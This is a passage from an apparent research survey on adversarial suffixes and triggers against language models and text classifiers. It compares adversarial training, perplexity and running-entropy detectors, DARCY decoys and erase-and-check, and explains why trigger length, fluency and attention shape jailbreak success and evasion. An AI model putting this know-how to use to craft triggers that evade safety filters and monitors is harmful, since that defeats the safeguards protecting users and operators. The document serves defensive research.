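Training on suffixes also helped against two attacks that don't use them. A role-play attack succeeded on 76% of requests to Vicuna-7B before the training, 39% after training with five-token suffixes, 15% with ten tokens and none with 20 or more. An attack that rewords the whole request was harder to stop. Its success rate on the same model fell from 84% to 53% with five-token training, and 50-token training did no better, at 55%.

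On Mistral-7B, training with 20-token suffixes also did better than Circuit Breakers, a defence that changes how a model represents harmful content internally. GCG succeeded on 6% to 11% of requests after training with short suffixes and on 20% to 28% with Circuit Breakers. The two defences did about equally well on Llama-3-8B.

The training made the models less useful. Fu and colleagues had a judge model compare the trained models' answers to ordinary questions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The judge preferred the trained models' answers close to half of the time or more, which Fu and colleagues describe as comparable quality. But in a later study, models from the same five families without adversarial training scored 77% to 91% on the same comparison, so a score near 50% is a large drop.

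### Newer methods avoid searching for suffixes

That later study, *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), examines a much faster kind of adversarial training. It slightly shifts the embeddings of the tokens already in the request instead of searching for harmful token sequences. Training a model with seven or eight billion parameters took 13 to 18 minutes, compared with 9 to 20 hours for the suffix-based method, although the two studies may have used different hardware.

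This continuous training reduced GCG's success from 75% to 7% on Mistral-7B and from 71% to 21% on Qwen2.5-7B. But it also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers against Davinci003 from 91% to 16%. Fu and Wang raised that score to 29% by adding a penalty on the model's embedding matrix, with little change in protection against GCG.

This method uses no training suffix, so there is no training length to choose. In the accompanying theory, the defender chooses how far the embeddings can shift, and larger shifts lower the bound on the error. A longer attack still raises the bound, but the theory has no direct counterpart to the square-root relation.

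The number of tokens covered can still matter when training adjusts a model's internal representations. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, protected classifiers by training a small correction to the representations of the last tokens in a text. On film reviews, GCG with a 10-token suffix succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token and 26% when it covered the last 20. Accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed about the same.

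He and colleagues explain that attention carries information from earlier suffix tokens to the final one, so correcting only the final token leaves a way around the defence. Their proof guarantees protection only if the whole attack fits inside the corrected stretch. This condition is stricter than the square-root relation but doesn't contradict it, because it concerns the positions a defence covers, while the square-root relation concerns the length of the suffixes used in training.

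The same study also shows why researchers might still train on real suffixes. In a password-checking task with inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, a 10-token suffix makes up at least a third of the combined text. GCG succeeded 4% of the time against a model trained on real 10-token suffixes, compared with 52% against the new method and 88% against a more computationally demanding form of training on internal representations. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, training on real suffixes needed about 22 times as much computation per step as that more demanding internal method.

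Neither of these two 2026 studies varies suffix length in both training and testing in its main experiments. No one appears to have published a test of the square-root relation on chat models released after 2024.

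## Detecting triggers: how length changes what a filter can see

A defender can use a detector to look for triggers in the input, instead of training the model to resist them. The system can then block any text the detector flags or check it more carefully. For chat models, stealth mostly means getting past such a detector. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people don't check what users send to these models, so an attacker gains little by hiding a suffix from human readers.

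### How a trigger shifts the average

The simplest detectors compute a text's perplexity and flag it above a threshold. Suppose a text has *n* ordinary tokens with an average loss of *a*, and a trigger adds *m* tokens with an average loss of *b*. The total loss is *na* + *mb*, spread over *n* + *m* tokens, so the average is

$$\frac{na + mb}{n + m} = a + \frac{m}{n+m}\,(b - a)$$

The rise equals the trigger's share of the text multiplied by the gap between the two losses. This is exact for a suffix because a language model scores text from left to right, so the suffix doesn't affect the loss of the ordinary tokens before it. A trigger at the start can also change the loss of the words that follow.

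A windowed filter divides the text into short stretches and flags the text if any stretch has a high average. The table compares the two filters on a 100-token text, with *a* = 4 and *b* = 10, for the case where as much of the trigger as possible falls into one ten-token window.

| Trigger tokens | Average loss, whole text | Highest average loss in a ten-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
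| 3 | 4.17 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 5.71 | 10.0 |

Three trigger tokens raise the average loss over the whole text by only 0.17. Ordinary differences in wording can easily hide a rise that small. In the example from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" raised GPT-2's loss by 0.55. Twenty trigger tokens raise the average by 1, which takes the perplexity from 55 to 148.

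The same trigger is harder to detect with a whole-text filter when the text is longer. At a threshold of 5, the filter needs 20 trigger tokens in a 100-token text but 100 in a 500-token text. The window avoids this dilution, and three trigger tokens are enough to raise its average to 5.8. Once a trigger fills a window, extra tokens can't raise the average further, but they make it more certain that some window is full. If the filter cuts the text into separate blocks of ten, a ten-token trigger may be split evenly between two blocks and raise each average to only 7, while a trigger of 19 or more tokens always fills at least one block.

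These effects depend on the gap between *a* and *b*. If the trigger's tokens are as predictable as the rest of the text, the gap is zero and length adds no signal to either filter. If they are more predictable than the rest, a longer trigger makes the text look more ordinary.

Consistent with this, the filter that Raina and colleagues tried on automatic graders detected four-word phrases only slightly more easily than two-word ones.

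### The filters of 2023

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five chat models of six or seven billion parameters, using 20-token suffixes from the GCG attack. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any unaltered request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The whole-text filter let through 1% of the attacked requests on one model and none on the others. The windowed filter, which used ten-token windows, let through none on any model.

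These conditions favoured the whole-text filter. AdvBench requests average only 16 tokens (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*), so a 20-token suffix makes up more than half of the combined text. With the losses from the example above, the suffix would raise the average loss from 4 to 7.3.

The filters also flagged ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval test set. The whole-text filter raised a false alarm 6.3% of the time and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a worst case of 16% on the model Guanaco. This is probably because the AdvBench requests used to set the threshold are short, plain English sentences, which made it too low for more varied text. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to drop about one ordinary request in ten, and suggest passing flagged requests to another defence instead of refusing them.

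They also compared trigger lengths, using suffixes from a search for low-perplexity text that would still break the model's refusal. The table shows how often these suffixes succeeded and how often they passed a filter with ten-token windows.

| Trigger tokens | Attack success | Passed the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 27% |
| 10 | 52% | 32% |
| 20 | 32% | 17% |

The filter caught the longest triggers most often, as the averaging formula predicts. But it caught 27% of ten-token triggers and 32% of five-token ones, even though five tokens can fill only half a window. One possible reason is that a search with only five places has to use less predictable tokens, which raises *b*. The tests used 100 requests, so the difference could also be chance. In this test, the 20-token triggers were both weaker and easier to detect than the ten-token ones.

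In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) looked more closely at false alarms. They computed GPT-2 perplexity for about 1,400 prompts with GCG suffixes and 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the attacked prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts did too, and a few had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores also occurred with code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English.

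A single odd token can make the average loss of a short prompt extreme. In a two-token prompt, losses of 10 and 4 average 7. A 40-token prompt would need 20 tokens with a loss of 10 to reach the same average if the rest had a loss of 4, which seldom happens in ordinary writing. The same perplexity is therefore more suspicious in a long text than in a short one.

Alon and Kamfonas accordingly trained a classifier on two numbers, the perplexity of the prompt and its length in tokens. They judged it by the F2 score, which counts missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

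$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

A filter scores 83% if it catches every attack but half of its alarms are false, and 56% if all of its alarms are correct but it catches only half of the attacks.

| Detector | All attacks | Without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and prompt length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

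The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks in the test data. The reported counts and scores are consistent with about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. But the classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which are fluent and have perplexities similar to normal text.

The added feature is the length of the whole prompt, not of the trigger. Every GCG search started from 20 exclamation marks, so the study doesn't compare short and long triggers. Prompt length would probably help less against a three-token trigger on a short request, which would look more like the short, odd prompts that the classifier learned to accept.

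### How perplexity filters perform now

Later attacks produce much more fluent suffixes, which shrinks the difference in perplexity that these filters rely on. Howe and colleagues measured perplexity before and after a BEAST attack on 21 texts from two tasks, one of them spam detection. Average perplexity rose in only nine texts, and maximum perplexity in only two. Perplexity also varied so much between texts that any single threshold would miss many attacks or flag many innocent texts. The researchers conclude that such a filter could support other defences but is not practical alone.

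Google had a similar experience with Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter for emails that the model retrieves, which may contain hidden instructions. On Gemini 1.5 models, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) ran a harder and larger test. They collected 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attacks, four of them newer than GCG, and 1,012 ordinary prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. They compared perplexity filters with their own detector on six open chat models from 2023 and 2024.

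Their detector follows the model's uncertainty from token to token. At each position *t*, it takes the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the loss the model should expect on the next token. It subtracts the typical entropy over the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) and divides by the typical spread. The result, *Z*, is about zero when the user's text is as predictable as those instructions. The detector then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

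$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total *W* reaches a threshold *h*. A single surprising word raises *W* until the following words bring it back down, but a suffix that keeps the model slightly more uncertain than usual raises *W* with every token.

Trigger length therefore affects the total differently than an average. If each suffix token has a *Z* of 0.5 and the threshold is 10, the total takes 20 tokens to rise from zero to the threshold, whether the request before the suffix has 16 tokens or 500. A suffix of ten such tokens would go undetected. The measured totals rose quickly on GCG suffixes and more slowly on more fluent ones, so a fluent suffix needs more tokens to be detected. However, the main results pool suffixes of all lengths, so they do not measure this effect directly.

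The table gives the range across the six models. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random attacked prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 0.46–0.51 | 0.67 |
| Best windowed perplexity | 0.77–0.91 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Running total | 0.82–0.91 | 0.77–0.85 |

Whole-text perplexity does no better than guessing, and its F1 is the same as that of a filter that flags everything. This is largely because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the ordinary prompts to make it fail. It would do better on everyday traffic, which has fewer odd prompts. Measuring perplexity over windows still helped a great deal, so many fluent suffixes must contain at least a few improbable tokens. The best window size was 1, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the model. Windows of 20 tokens did worst on all six models, because a wide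 window mixes the suffix with more ordinary text.

The running total seems to matter more than the choice of entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of ordinary loss reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a running total of entropy and 0.74 for the best windowed filter. The running total was also good at locating suffixes. On the same model, 80% of the prompts it flagged had alarms only inside a suffix, and the other 20% were false alarms on ordinary prompts. For windowed filters, between 17% and 46% of flagged prompts had alarms only inside a suffix.

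The running total's advantage did not extend to unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues left one attack out while setting the threshold and then tested on it, the running total did about as well as the best window or slightly worse. They see the detector mainly as a first stage before a slower safety model. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, it cut the number that the slower model had to read by 17% to 22%, with about the same quality of detection.

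### Decoys that attract the search

Perplexity filters look for strange text, but a defender can also prepare the model so that it reveals triggers. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, do this for text classifiers with decoys they call trapdoors. Their method, DARCY, has three steps:

1. For each label, choose words that push the classifier toward that label without resembling the decoys for other labels. In their example, "queen gambit" is the decoy for positive reviews.
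2. Add the decoy to a sample of negative reviews, label those copies as positive, and train the classifier on them along with the normal data.
3. Train a small detector to recognise how the classifier's last layer responds when a decoy is present.

The decoys are an easy way for the gradient-guided search of Wallace and colleagues to lower its loss, so the search tends to settle on a decoy or on words that act like one. The detector recognises the response these words produce, so it can catch near matches as well as the decoys themselves.

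The table shows the results with five decoys per label against an attacker who doesn't know about them. The first figure in each cell is the share of attacked texts that DARCY detected, and the second is the share of ordinary texts it flagged by mistake.

| Dataset | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 99.5% / 1.0% | 100% / 1.1% | 100% / 4.0% |
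| Subjective or objective sentences | 96.0% / 1.2% | 100% / 1.5% | 100% / 6.2% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 100% / 0.8% | 99.3% / 2.4% | 100% / 1.6% |
| News topics (AG News) | 99.8% / 6.8% | 100% / 11.0% | 95.4% / 0.1% |

The filter detects nearly all triggers, but its false-alarm rate averages about 3% across these 12 results, while the paper's text gives an average below 1%.

Le and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defense. Such an attacker could reduce detection to nearly zero when there was one decoy per label, but detection stayed above 98% with ten or more decoys. If the attacker could use the detector while searching for a trigger, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of decoys. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) later described triggers that do not activate the decoys because the classifier represents the attacked texts much like genuine ones.

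DARCY's design does not inherently make longer triggers easier to detect. Detection depends on whether the trigger produces the response that the detector has learned, not on an average over the text's tokens. Le and colleagues did not test this by varying trigger length, but they showed that DARCY can detect very short triggers. A three-token trigger at the end of news articles cut a fake-news classifier's accuracy from 75% overall to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news, and DARCY with three decoys detected up to 99% of such attacks on average.

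The same three-word trigger barely changed readers' ratings. In a survey of 78 people, the average readability score out of 10 went from 7.5 to 7.8 for 50-word articles and from 7.4 to 7.0 for 500-word ones. The participants rated readability and did not look for tampering, so the survey gives little evidence about whether they noticed the trigger.

### Deleting tokens until the request reappears

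Every detector so far can fail against a trigger of a new kind. Kumar and colleagues built one with a guarantee that holds for any trigger up to a chosen length. Their method, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes of up to *d* tokens, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to *d*.
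3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter objects to any version.

If an attacker adds a seven-token suffix to a request, erase-and-check recovers the original request when it deletes the last seven tokens. If the filter flags that request as harmful, erase-and-check also flags the prompt with the suffix, whether the suffix is fluent or gibberish.

With *d* = 20, the guarantee covers suffixes of one to 20 tokens. For a 21-token suffix, even the shortest version still contains one trigger token, so the guarantee no longer applies, though the method may still catch the prompt.

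The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without a trigger, so it stays the same at every length up to *d*. It was 92% when the filter was Llama 2 and 100% when it was DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The 100% figure comes from only 120 requests, so the true miss rate could still be one or two per cent.

The filter needs this help against longer triggers. Used alone, DistilBERT detected every harmful request that had no suffix, but 12-token GCG suffixes reduced its detection rate to zero. Longer triggers are thus harder for an ordinary safety classifier to detect, because the classifier is itself a model that a trigger can fool.

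### The cost of a longer guarantee

A defender who wants to cover longer triggers has to run more checks. For suffixes, the number is *d* + 1, counting the whole prompt. If the trigger can be a block anywhere in the text, the method must try each block length at each position, so the number grows roughly with the length of the text times *d*. If the attacker can scatter single tokens through a text of *N* tokens, it must try every set of up to *d* tokens:

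$$\text{checks} = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{N}{i}$$

For a prompt of 40 tokens, including the trigger, this gives:

| Longest trigger covered (*d*) | Suffix | One block anywhere | Scattered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 80 | 821 |
| 4 | 5 | 155 | 102,091 |
| 6 | 7 | 226 | 4,598,479 |
| 20 | 21 | 611 | about 619 billion |

Raising the trigger length *d* from two to six tokens adds only four checks if the filter covers suffixes, but multiplies the number of checks by 5,600 if it covers scattered tokens. Measured times for scattered tokens also rise steeply on ordinary prompts, which average only 14 tokens. The fast DistilBERT filter took 0.32 seconds per prompt for *d* = 2, 4.59 seconds for *d* = 4 and 28.11 seconds for *d* = 6. Kumar and colleagues know of no attack that scatters its tokens this way, so the versions that need fewer checks cover the attacks in use.

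For a single block, the time rose only from 0.28 seconds at *d* = 10 to 0.30 seconds at *d* = 30. That is probably because most test prompts had too few tokens left to delete, so longer prompts would take more time.

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. The harmless question "How do I steal a car in a video game?" becomes harmful when the method deletes its last four words. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would flag about 2% of safe prompts and 611 checks would flag about 46%. Real errors are not independent, and training can reduce them. Kumar and colleagues included shortened safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data, and the model still labelled about 98% of safe prompts correctly when the method covered blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2, which had no such training, labelled at least 97% correctly when the method covered suffixes.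 Its accuracy fell faster with blocks, which they tested only up to 12 tokens.

A defender can save time by giving up the guarantee. A version that ran the filter on a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of GCG attacks with suffixes of up to 20 tokens. For a 20-token suffix, only one of the 20 deletions removes the whole trigger, and a 30% sample includes that deletion less than a third of the time. Removing part of the suffix must therefore usually be enough to stop it from fooling the filter.

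### Which detectors benefit from length

| Detector | Effect of a longer trigger |
|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | Easier to detect, if its tokens are less predictable than the text |
| Windowed perplexity | Easier until it fills a window, then little change |
| Running total of entropy | Easier with each token that keeps uncertainty high |
| DARCY | No dependence expected, but no test at different lengths |
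| Safety classifier alone | Harder to detect |
| Erase-and-check | Guaranteed up to *d* tokens if the filter knows the request, no guarantee beyond |

Perplexity filters and erase-and-check have nearly opposite weaknesses. A three-token trigger barely changes the average perplexity of a whole text, but erase-and-check can cover it with little computation. A 100-token string of gibberish may exceed the length that erase-and-check guarantees, but a perplexity filter can spot it very easily. Running both would mainly miss long, fluent triggers, because they exceed the guaranteed length and their extra tokens do little to raise perplexity.

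## Why extra tokens usually help and why they sometimes do not

Longer triggers did more damage than shorter ones in most of the experiments on classifiers, graders and chat models, but nearly every kind of task had exceptions. A simple counting argument explains this tendency and helps identify what went wrong when a longer trigger is weaker.

### More triggers to choose from

A vocabulary of |*V*| tokens allows |*V*|<sup>*m*</sup> triggers of length *m*. With 20,000 words, there are 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> possible triggers of three words, 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> of five words, and about 2.6 × 10<sup>34</sup> of eight words.

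More options don't automatically include a better one, because no eight-word trigger is also a five-word trigger. But an attacker can pad a short trigger to make it longer. Let *t\** be the strongest trigger of length *m*, and suppose that adding some token *w* to it does no harm. The padded trigger is then at least as strong as *t\**, and the best trigger of length *m* + 1 is at least as strong as the padded one. If *A* is accuracy under attack on the search data,

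$$\min_{|t| = m+1} A(t) \;\le\; A(t^{*} + w) \;\le\; A(t^{*})$$

The left-hand inequality always holds. The right-hand one is the assumption that a harmless token exists.

The assumption is plausible because the attacker can try so many tokens. An extra word can go in any of four places in a three-word trigger, so a vocabulary of 20,000 words gives 80,000 ways to add one. Only one of these has to avoid weakening the attack overall. Since *A* is an average, the extra word can even weaken the attack on some inputs if it strengthens the attack enough on others.

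But such a token may not exist. A model could treat length itself as a sign of an attack, as Llama-3-8B may have done after adversarial training. On the grader UniEval, the search by Raina and colleagues sometimes found no harmless word to add.

The argument is also about the best trigger that exists, which a search may not find. One gradient-guided search in *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) tested 768 candidates per step for 34 steps, or about 26,000 in all. The Falcon models they studied have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10<sup>19</sup> sequences of four tokens and 10<sup>48</sup> of ten. Gradients point the search toward promising candidates, but the same number of tests still covers a much smaller fraction of the longer sequences. Wallace and colleagues kept their beams small to save computation and note that larger ones might give better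 results.

### Failed search or overfitted trigger?

When a longer trigger does worse than a shorter one, a researcher can look for the cause by comparing the two on the data used for the search. If the longer trigger is weaker there too, the search failed, because an equally strong trigger of that length almost certainly existed. If it is weaker only on held-out data or on another model, it has overfitted, and its extra tokens exploit quirks of the examples or the model used in the search.

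Song and colleagues published the figures needed for this test. The table shows accuracy under attack, first on the development set, which they used for the search, and then on held-out data.

| Triggers and inputs | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, negative reviews | 10.51% / 9.10% | 6.31% / 5.26% | 1.87% / 2.85% |
| Ordinary, contradictions | 46.55% / 47.20% | 13.24% / 13.44% | 22.76% / 23.02% |
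| Natural, positive reviews | 40.54% / 43.01% | 26.35% / 25.85% | 27.25% / 26.95% |
| Natural, contradictions | 54.58% / 54.56% | 39.48% / 40.07% | 25.90% / 26.78% |

On contradictions, the ordinary eight-word trigger leaves accuracy 9.5 points higher than the five-word one, even on the data used to search for triggers, so the search failed. Length could explain this only if every way of adding three words to "mammals tall beings interact near" made the model classify at least 310 more of the roughly 3,300 pairs correctly, which is very hard to believe.

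An unlucky starting point is an unlikely cause, since 256 random restarts did not improve the ordinary search. The search may instead have had a slightly wrong objective, because it minimises the model's loss on the wrong label rather than the model's accuracy. If a trigger gives the wrong label a probability of 0.49 on each of two reviews, the model still classifies both correctly, and the average loss is 0.71. If another trigger gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 on one review and 0.1 on the other, it fools the model once, but the average loss is 1.20. The search would therefore select the first trigger, even though it fools the model on neither review.

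A simple safeguard is to start the search for an eight-word trigger from the five-word trigger plus three neutral words, and to keep that padded trigger if the search finds nothing better.

The natural triggers for positive reviews also got slightly weaker between five and eight words, but the difference on the search data is only four reviews out of 444. The counting argument is also less convincing here because these phrases had to come from a text generator, which might not produce the five-word phrase with three harmless words added.

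The table shows little overfitting. On negative reviews, the eight-word trigger did about one point worse on held-out data than on the search data, while the shorter triggers did slightly better. One point is about four reviews, so chance could explain the eight-word trigger's drop.

Statistical learning theory gives a reason to expect more overfitting from longer triggers, and also a limit on it. If the search data are *n* random examples, then with probability 1 − *δ*, no trigger of length *m* leaves accuracy on new examples from the same source higher than on the search data by more than

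$$\sqrt{\frac{m \ln |V| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, 3,300 search examples and *δ* = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 7 percentage points for three-word triggers and 11 for eight-word triggers. The limit grows roughly with the square root of trigger length, because there are more possible longer triggers and so a greater chance that some suit the search data by chance. The real gaps are much smaller than this.

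This limit does not apply when the attacker moves to another model, where overfitting is clearest. The question-answering triggers that Wallace and colleagues improved on other models by deleting tokens had been stronger at full length on the model used to find them. Similarly, the fourth word of the grader phrase helped on FlanT5, the model used to find it, but hurt on GPT-3.5.

The cause is unclear in other cases. The five-token plateau in document retrieval may be a search failure, and either problem could explain why the universal suffixes of 25 and 30 tokens did worse than a 20-token one.

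### Search quality can matter more than length

Song and colleagues also tried their random attack, which keeps the best of 256 candidates, on the film-review classifier. They used random strings of words and random phrases from their text generator. The table compares the results with those of the two gradient-guided searches. Each cell gives held-out accuracy on positive reviews, then on negative ones.

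| Method | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 random strings | 49.17% / 32.79% | 47.19% / 23.90% | 41.58% / 20.07% |
| Ordinary search | 18.92% / 9.10% | 10.67% / 5.26% | 15.51% / 2.85% |
| Best of 256 random phrases | 54.46% / 66.78% | 50.28% / 43.75% | 43.23% / 39.69% |
| Natural search | 43.01% / 19.96% | 25.85% / 17.11% | 26.95% / 8.55% |

On negative reviews, a three-word trigger found by search cut accuracy to 9.10%, while the best random eight-word trigger cut it only to 20.07%. At three words, using search instead of random choice lowered accuracy by 24 points on negative reviews and 30 on positive ones. Lengthening random triggers from three words to eight lowered it by only 13 and 8 points.

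Length still has an effect of its own. The random methods try 256 candidates at every length, so longer triggers get no extra search effort, yet all four of their results improve with each increase in length. In the ordinary search on positive reviews, by contrast, the eight-word trigger was weaker than the five-word one. Comparing random strings is therefore a useful check on a length experiment, because it can't fail in the way a complicated search can.

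### Taking attention away from the input

The counting argument applies to every kind of model but does not explain what extra tokens do inside one. In transformers, they act partly through attention, the step in which each token gathers information from the others. The model gives every token a positive raw weight and divides it by the total, so the final weights sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' vectors. Any weight given to an added token therefore comes from the tokens already there.

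Suppose the raw weights of the original input add up to 20 and each trigger token has a raw weight of 5. A trigger of *m* tokens then receives

$$\frac{5m}{20 + 5m}$$

of the attention. One token gets 5/25, or 20%. Three get 15/35, or 43%, and ten get 50/70, or 71%. The returns diminish, since the first token gains 20 percentage points and the tenth adds only about two. A longer input also weakens the trigger. If the input's raw weights added up to 100, ten trigger tokens would get only 33%.

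Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit of this form for a single attention layer. They call the tokens that someone chooses in order to steer the model control tokens. With *k* of them, their contribution to the layer's output can't be larger than

$$\frac{k e^{\alpha}}{g + k e^{\alpha}} \cdot c$$

where *g* is the total raw weight of the input, *e*<sup>*α*</sup> is the highest raw weight a control token can have, and *c* is the largest vector it can contribute. With *g* = 20 and *e*<sup>*α*</sup> = 5, the fraction gives the same 20%, 43% and 71% as above.

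The limit means that short prompts can't produce some outputs. Without control tokens, part of the layer's output vector points in a different direction from the output the attacker wants. The control tokens have to cancel that part, and they can't if its length is greater than *k* × *c* × *e*<sup>*α*</sup>/*g*. In the example, with *c* = 1, each token adds 0.25 to this threshold. If the unwanted part has a length of 0.9, three or fewer tokens will fail. With four, the theorem no longer rules out success, but it doesn't guarantee it.

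The review *When control meets large language models* (2026) says this theorem shows that longer control inputs expand the set of outputs that attention layers can reach. This somewhat overstates the result, because the theorem shows only that fewer outputs are provably impossible with longer inputs.

### What the attention example leaves out

In practice, tokens get unequal weights. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) examines attacks that plant misleading passages among the documents a language model uses as sources. When the attacks succeeded, a few tokens in the planted passages received very high attention, in some cases more than entire genuine passages. In the example above, a single token with a raw weight of 40 would get 67% of the attention. Adding nine tokens with a raw weight of 1 each would raise the trigger's share only to 71%, about what ten tokens with a raw weight of 5 each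 would get.

The weights also don't show what the tokens contribute. Adding weak tokens to a strong trigger takes attention from both its strong tokens and the input. If a strong token and the input each have a raw weight of 20, each gets half of the attention. If four filler tokens with a weight of 5 each are added, the strong token, the input and the filler as a whole each get a third. The strong token and the input still get equal attention, so whether the attack gets weaker depends on what the filler contributes.

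Measurements on chat models suggest that the choice of tokens matters. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that suffixes from a gradient-guided search contributed over 1.5 times as much to the attention output just before the model's answer as other kinds of suffix did. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) reports that, in attacks that try to extract a developer's hidden instructions, the attacker's tokens made up a larger share of the most-attended tokens when the attack succeeded than when it failed, especially on Llama 2.

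A transformer also has many layers, each with its own attention weights. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that attacks that put their tokens before a request can succeed even though most layers still attend mainly to the request. Some earlier layers gave the added tokens more attention than later layers did. An attack can therefore succeed without receiving a large share of attention in every layer.

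Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover the non-linear steps between layers or the combined effect of several layers. Attention also cannot explain the curves for the news and film-review LSTMs, which have no attention weights. The counting argument applies to those models too, so it is the more general explanation.

### How far real tokens can steer a model

Bhargava and colleagues also ran experiments with real tokens. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a short prompt that, placed before the passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The table shows how often they found such a prompt with at most ten tokens.

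| Chosen next token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that really came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Random | 46.4% | – | – |

These are minimum figures, since a better search might have found more prompts. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four or fewer prompt tokens, and a token's original rank had little relation to how long the prompt had to be.

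The share of targets still out of reach fell roughly exponentially as the maximum length grew, so each added token removed about the same fraction of the remainder. If that fraction were 30%, a share of 10% would fall to 7% with one more token and to 4.9% with two. The absolute gains shrink even though each token is about as effective as the last, as with the overall reply score in the grader attacks.

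The curve can't fall as prompts get longer, because a target counted as reachable at ten tokens if any shorter prompt had worked. The researchers used one search method for prompts of up to three tokens and another for longer ones. They searched separately for each passage and target, so a universal trigger would probably need to be longer to be as reliable.

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tried to force longer outputs. In a test on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, he replaced tokens at the start of a random 40-token text to make the model continue with specific, randomly chosen tokens. To succeed half the time, he had to control 11.7 tokens for one output token, 16.7 for two and 33.4 for four. He summarises this as about eight input tokens per output token.

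Doubling the output from two tokens to four doubled the number of input tokens needed, which suggests a linear relation, but three measurements on one model are weak evidence. The search made a single pass from left to right and never revised an earlier choice, so a better search might need fewer tokens. Fort's figure of 11.7 tokens for a 50% chance of reaching one random target is close to the result for Falcon-7B, where up to ten tokens reached 46% of random targets.

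Making a model produce random text is harder than making it produce text it has memorised. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) proposes measuring how well a model has memorised a text by finding the shortest prompt that makes it produce the text exactly. If five tokens elicit a 20-token quotation, each input token accounts for four output tokens, compared with about an eighth of a token in Fort's test. How much output each trigger token can control therefore depends heavily on what the model is already inclined to write.

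### Much stronger control over internal vectors

In most of his experiments, Fort changed the activations of the first few tokens rather than the tokens themselves. Activations are the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. An attacker can set each number in such a vector freely, instead of choosing from a fixed vocabulary. Someone who can only type text can't do this, but Fort points out that some systems insert images or retrieved documents directly as vectors.

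He found that the number of output tokens an attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a$$

Here *a* is the number of controlled tokens, *t*<sub>max</sub> is the output length at which half of the attempts succeed, and *κ* is a constant for each model. On Pythia-70M, *κ* was 24, so controlling the activations of two tokens could determine about 48 output tokens.

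Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran a similar test on newer models. For each text, they trained one vector until a model given that vector could reproduce the text. The table compares how much random text each kind of control could produce. Fort's figures are for 50% success, whereas Kuratov and colleagues required 99% of the tokens to be correct.

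| Study | Model | What the attacker controls | Output tokens per controlled token or vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Pythia-70M | Real tokens | 0.12 |
| Fort | Pythia-70M | Activations | 24 |
| Fort | Pythia-1.4B | Activations | 119–128 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | One learned vector | 139 |
| Kuratov and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | One learned vector | 316 |
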